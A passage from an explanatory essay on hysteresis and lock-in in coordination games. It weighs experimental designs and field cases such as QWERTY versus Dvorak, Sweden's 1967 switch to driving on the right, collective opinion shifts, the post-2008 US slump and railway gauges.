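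Expectations about the parameter's future direction are the hardest mechanism to rule out. Romero told players that payoffs might change from round to round, but not how. After fifteen rounds of rising costs, a player could reasonably expect the rise to continue, and after a turning point could expect costs to fall. In one of Weber's groups, members came to expect that the lowest effort would fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own effort in advance, which helped make the expectation true.

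### A design to separate the explanations

The most informative change to Romero's design would be to vary how far the cost falls before it rises again. Groups could start at a high cost, settle at low effort, and reach a cost of 0.5. The cost would then fall below zero and come back in some groups, as in the original experiment, and turn around at 0.2 in others. Logit players should return to high effort only in the first case, whatever their precision, because the low-effort branch survives at any cost above 1/8. If the smaller fall worked about as well, the change in cost would be acting as a signal to move together, as the bonuses seem to have done.

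Further changes, made just before the rounds at a cost of 0.5, would test the other mechanisms:

| Change | If players follow a branch | Result that would favour another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the two actions new names and swap the buttons | no effect | effort depends less on history: habit |
| Mix players from different groups that had the same path and the same outcomes, and tell them so | no effect | successful players become more cautious: trust in particular partners |
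| Measure attitudes to risk beforehand and balance the groups | no effect | effort depends less on history: selection |
| Tell some groups that the cost will rise next and others that it will fall | no effect | the two sets of groups diverge: expectations |

The speed of change also needs testing. Romero used a single speed, so the results cannot show whether the loop would persist if the cost changed more slowly, which is Bernstein's test for hysteresis. In groups of four, however, a slower experiment gives each group more time to switch outcomes by chance, which would narrow the loop even if the theory were right. Larger groups would reduce the role of chance, but in the minimum-effort game they collapse to the lowest effort. A game like that of the two conventions would work better, because payoffs depend on the share of people choosing each action and one person's mistake does little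 harm.

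## Evidence from technology, norms and economies

Outside the laboratory, nobody can raise b, lower it again and watch a whole population respond. Field evidence for hysteresis therefore has to come from populations that behave differently under the same conditions because their pasts differ, or from a population that jumps at one value of b as b rises and at a lower value as b falls. To show that people are stuck with a worse convention, a study must also show that a better one was available and that people would have gained more than they lost by switching to it.

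### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, which led to the QWERTY layout. Remington took over the machine in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with this layout. Other inventors then found ways to avoid jams, and some of their machines had layouts that David considers more sensible. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

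David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Firms wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most firms had. Changing a machine's layout was also getting cheaper and retraining typists more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

The economist Brian Arthur supplied much of the theory. In his 1989 example, the first adopter of technology A earns 10 and the first adopter of B earns 4. Both payoffs rise with the number of adopters, and B's is higher than A's beyond 30 adopters. But newcomers who compare only current payoffs all pick A. David also uses a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors about people who choose one after another. If each choice of a keyboard makes the next person more likely to choose it, and this advantage grows without limit, one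 keyboard ends up with the whole market, and early chance events can decide which one.

David's argument that the market chose the wrong keyboard depends on there being a better one. He cites the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s and US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

### The case against Dvorak's keyboard

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They retold the story for a wider audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In a Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%.

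But the study measured the two groups differently. For Dvorak's keyboard it compared the first test with the last, and for QWERTY it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hides part of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's top expert on such studies. Earle Strong, a later investigator, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

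Strong ran a more careful test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and improved more slowly than the QWERTY group. The government decided in 1956 to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

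Strong's test shows whether an employer should retrain its typists, not which keyboard a beginner should learn. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak's keyboard after 104 hours of training. At that rate, they would need to type for about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to recover the training time. A beginner would get the same advantage without retraining. But the advantage may not be real, because the study had no group that practised on QWERTY for as long.

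Computers provide another test because their users can easily change the keyboard layout. Someone who switches to Dvorak's layout on their own computer hardly needs anyone else to follow, which corresponds to a very small network benefit k in the two-convention game. If the payoff is kx + b from New and k(1 − x) from Old, Old is an equilibrium only while b is below k. Few computer users have switched, so for most of them the advantage is probably smaller than the effort of relearning. Schools and shared machines still favour QWERTY, but coordination is unlikely to be the main reason it persists today.

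### Whether anyone could have done better

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis count a loss as a market failure only if it is remediable, meaning that someone knew of a feasible alternative whose benefits exceeded all its costs, including the cost of organizing the change. This excludes early choices that are hard to reverse but do no harm, and those that people regret only with hindsight. Showing that people adopted a worse keyboard would therefore not be enough to prove a market failure.

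They also doubt that remediable losses last, because whoever owns the better technology can pay people to start using it. In Arthur's example with a hundred adopters, a single owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, while an owner of A could spend only 1,450. This is a good argument about patented products, but it doesn't apply to a convention that nobody owns, because nobody can collect the later gains.

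Under this definition, hysteresis can occur without a remediable loss, which also settles part of the dispute. When everyone uses Old at b = 0.5, each person would gain 0.5 a year if everyone switched. If organizing the switch costs more than these gains are worth, Liebowitz and Margolis would find nothing wrong with staying at Old, even though the population is still there only because of its past.

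Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, takes roughly this position, accepting that QWERTY became locked in but denying that it was inferior. On Remington's early machines, typebars tended to jam when two neighbours struck in quick succession. Kay counted how often this would happen in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Roughly once every |
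|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

QWERTY was therefore an excellent layout for its original machine. But in 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter that let typists see what they were typing and had a different typebar arrangement. Dvorak's layout, had it existed, would have jammed less than QWERTY on this machine. Underwood used QWERTY anyway because it was already the standard.

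This is better evidence of hysteresis than the Navy's figures, because the layout outlasted the original reason for it. Kay traces other countries' keyboards to the same problem. German typewriters swapped Y and Z so that Y, which hardly occurs in German, sat among the crowded typebars. Computers have no typebars, yet Germans still use this layout. The comparison isn't perfect, because Z is common in German and may belong on the more central key anyway.

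Kay goes further and argues that QWERTY would win every time if history ran again. This is harder to accept because it assumes that jamming would always be the main problem when the standard formed. The Spanish case also fits the argument poorly. In one Spanish novel, the letter pairs that distinguish the layouts would have brought neighbouring typebars together 1,330 times on QWERTY and never on the French layout, but Spanish typists got QWERTY. Kay suggests that the market was too small to justify an adaptation.

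The two original sides continued to disagree. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, rejected the critics' version of the facts, while Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, looked back on lock-in theory, whose empirical support they had challenged. On the evidence so far, QWERTY shows that a standard can outlive its purpose, but it is a poor example of a large, avoidable loss.

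### Sweden changes sides

Drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. CORE Econ's *Tipping points, instability, and lock-in* describes this as a move from one equilibrium to another. The switch took years of preparation, including publicity. The first hours were chaotic because drivers could not be sure that oncoming cars had switched, but driving on the right soon became normal.

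The roads, cars and drivers were almost the same a week before the switch and a week after it. The law had changed, but oncoming traffic alone gives drivers enough reason to keep to the usual side. Both conventions could therefore sustain themselves under nearly the same conditions, which is the clearest sign of bistability in any of these cases.

Gradual change could never have produced Sweden's switch to driving on the right. A lone driver on the wrong side risks a head-on collision, so no plausible advantage of driving on the right would have been enough for Sweden to reach the fold. A subsidy that persuaded drivers to switch gradually would have been a disaster, because the roads are most dangerous when half the drivers use each side. Everyone had to switch at the same time, and few other conventions have an authority that can set the time and reach every user.

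### Births, phones and applause

Most collective changes have no organizer. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud (2005) looked for signs of social influence in how fast such changes happen. Their model resembles the two-convention game, but with fixed differences in taste instead of noise. Each person adds up a personal preference, a slowly changing common influence F (which plays the role of b), and J times the average choice in the population, then says yes if the total is positive.

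As in the two-convention game, jumps and hysteresis occur only if J is large enough compared with the spread of preferences. Physicists call this model the random-field Ising model, and *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) notes that it successfully describes hysteresis in magnets.

To test the model without knowing people's preferences, Michard and Bouchaud compared the height h of the peak in the speed of change with its width w. If people ignore each other, a population with half the spread of preferences changes twice as fast in half the time, so h is proportional to 1/w. Influence alters this relation. For the two-convention game near the tip of the cusp, the equilibrium formula is approximately

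b ≈ εm + m³/3, with ε = 2/β − 1

The steepest slope of m against b is 1/ε. The curve stays about this steep until the cubic term catches up with the first, which happens when m is around √ε and b is around ε^(3/2). So h grows as 1/ε while w shrinks as ε^(3/2), and h is proportional to w^(−2/3). A peak that is eight times narrower is then four times as high, instead of eight. The data gave these exponents:

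| Change | Data | Exponent (2/3 with strong influence, 1 with none) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in birth rates | 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Spread of mobile phones | 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| End of applause | 17 recordings from one concert studio | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

These figures come from the main text, because the abstract swaps the first two. All three are closer to 2/3 than to 1. Michard and Bouchaud add that the contraceptive pill alone cannot explain the fall in births, because births fell much more abruptly in West Germany than in Portugal. A fourth test, on crime in US states, failed because all the states changed in much the same way.

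The agreement is striking for such different data, but other explanations remain possible. The samples are small, and typical errors of 20% in the heights and widths are about as large as the scatter of the points. An exponent below 1 means only that sharper peaks contain a smaller part of the total change, which could happen without any influence if some countries had a uniform majority and a very varied minority.

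Even if influence is the right explanation, the results provide little evidence about hysteresis. Michard and Bouchaud's analysis places births and phones in the smooth regime, where the model has only one equilibrium for each F. Some applause stopped within about a second, too quickly to distinguish from the echo of the room. The model predicts this for strong influence, but an audience might also stop at once because a performer starts to speak. Nobody observed a jump in the opposite direction, either. Sweden's birth rate rose again in the late 1980s, which Michard and Bouchaud attribute to government incentives, but they did not compare this rise with the earlier fall.

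### A slump that outlasts its cause

After earlier postwar recessions, the US economy tended to return to its previous trend. After the recession of 2007–2009, it settled on a lower path. In *Coordinating Business Cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) explain this as a failure of coordination among firms. Each firm can pay a fixed cost to use a more productive technology, but doing so is worthwhile only if demand is high. Demand is high when other firms produce a lot, because their production creates income that people spend.

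As in other global games, firms in the model observe productivity with small errors, so only one pattern of choices is reasonable at any moment. Past choices affect current ones through the stock of capital. When many firms use the better technology, output and investment are high, so capital becomes plentiful and the technology is worthwhile again in the next period. When capital is scarce, few firms use the better technology, so investment stays low and capital remains scarce. The economy therefore has two stable states at intermediate levels of productivity.

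The size of a temporary shock determines which state the economy ends up in. If productivity suffers a negative shock of two standard deviations in each of two quarters, the economy recovers fairly quickly. A third such quarter delays the recovery considerably. If the shocks are three standard deviations in each of three quarters, the economy falls to the low state and stays there even after productivity has fully recovered.

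Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel then fed the model shocks that reproduce measured US productivity during the recession. These shocks were enough to push the model into the low state. Output, consumption and employment settled at lower levels, much as in the data, where they ended up about 10% below trend. The model fits investment less well. Investment initially fell by about 45% in the data and 32% in the model, and later settled about 25% below trend in the data and 15% below trend in the model.

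The calibrated model shows that the mechanism could be large enough, but it is only weak evidence that the mechanism operated. The calibration assumes that the United States moved from the high state to the low one. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel set the productivity gain from the better technology at 1.7% because firms' average productivity fell by about that much after 2007, so the lasting drop in productivity is partly assumed.

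The model also reproduces part of the negative skewness of output, meaning that output falls far below trend more often than it rises far above it. Skewness is −1.24 in the data, −0.46 in the model and zero in a standard model without the coordination problem. But the data are measured against the pre-recession trend, so a permanent drop from any cause would produce negative skewness. There is also only one such episode, and the economy has not jumped back, so nobody can compare the thresholds for the downward and upward jumps.

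### Other reasons why behaviour persists

Even a complete hysteresis loop would not prove that people are coordinating, because a single firm can produce one. In Avinash Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit, a firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it. It enters only when the price is high enough to justify the entry cost and leaves only when the price is low enough to justify the exit cost. Between these prices, it stays where it is, in or out of the market. Uncertainty about future prices widens the range, because waiting can save the firm from a move it would regret.

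The two conventions can show the same effect even when nobody cares what others use. Suppose New is worth b more than Old each year, and switching costs c. People who expect b to stay constant and discount the future at a rate r switch to New when b rises above rc, and back to Old when b falls below −rc. With a discount rate of 5% and a switching cost of two years' payoff, the hysteresis loop runs from b = −0.1 to b = 0.1. The loop remains however slowly b changes, so it passes Bernstein's test.

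David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, treats shared expectations and durable assets as separate reasons why history matters. Newcomers are the best way to tell them apart, because they have no old investment to protect. If sunk costs are the only obstacle, newcomers choose New as soon as it is better, and Old disappears as its users retire or their equipment wears out. If coordination is the obstacle, newcomers choose Old because everyone else uses it. Other causes leave different traces:

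| Cause of persistence | What newcomers choose | If conditions stay constant for a long time | After a temporary push moves everyone to New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | what most others use | Old remains | New remains |
| Sunk costs | the better option | Old disappears as investments wear out | New remains |
| Slow adjustment | the better option, once they know it | people gradually move to New | people stay if New is better |
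| Lasting differences between groups | what suits them personally | each group keeps its own choice | the group returns to Old |
| Interests that block change | what the blockers allow | Old remains while the blockers have power | the blockers try to restore Old |

Slow adjustment is a serious rival explanation for the American slump. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel cite models in which an economy stays in a bad state because firms rarely get the chance to change their technology, or because they learn slowly about conditions. Direct data on how often firms change technology and how quickly their forecasts improve would help separate these accounts. A permanent fall in productivity unrelated to coordination could also explain the slump, and the path of output alone cannot rule it out.

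Lasting differences between countries or regions are the main problem in comparing them. Two regions may use different conventions because their people want different things, and their histories may differ for the same reason. People who move between regions can help settle the question. Those who soon adopt the local convention are probably coordinating, while those who keep their old one are more likely following a preference or a habit.

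Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, show how the need to coordinate and the cost of conversion can combine to discourage change. According to *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred a different one. They had no track to replace, so they were coordinating with their neighbours. Existing railways rarely changed gauge unless their neighbours did too, but they also had to pay for the physical conversion. An isolated line would have faced only the conversion cost, so comparing isolated lines with connected ones would show how much the need to coordinate further discouraged change.

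The people involved also understood these feedbacks and tried to lock in the railway gauge they preferred, according to a review of Douglas Puffert's history of gauges quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010). A company may therefore impose a gauge to protect its own position, and coordination may preserve that gauge long after the company has gone. How efficient the historical choices of gauge were remains an open question.
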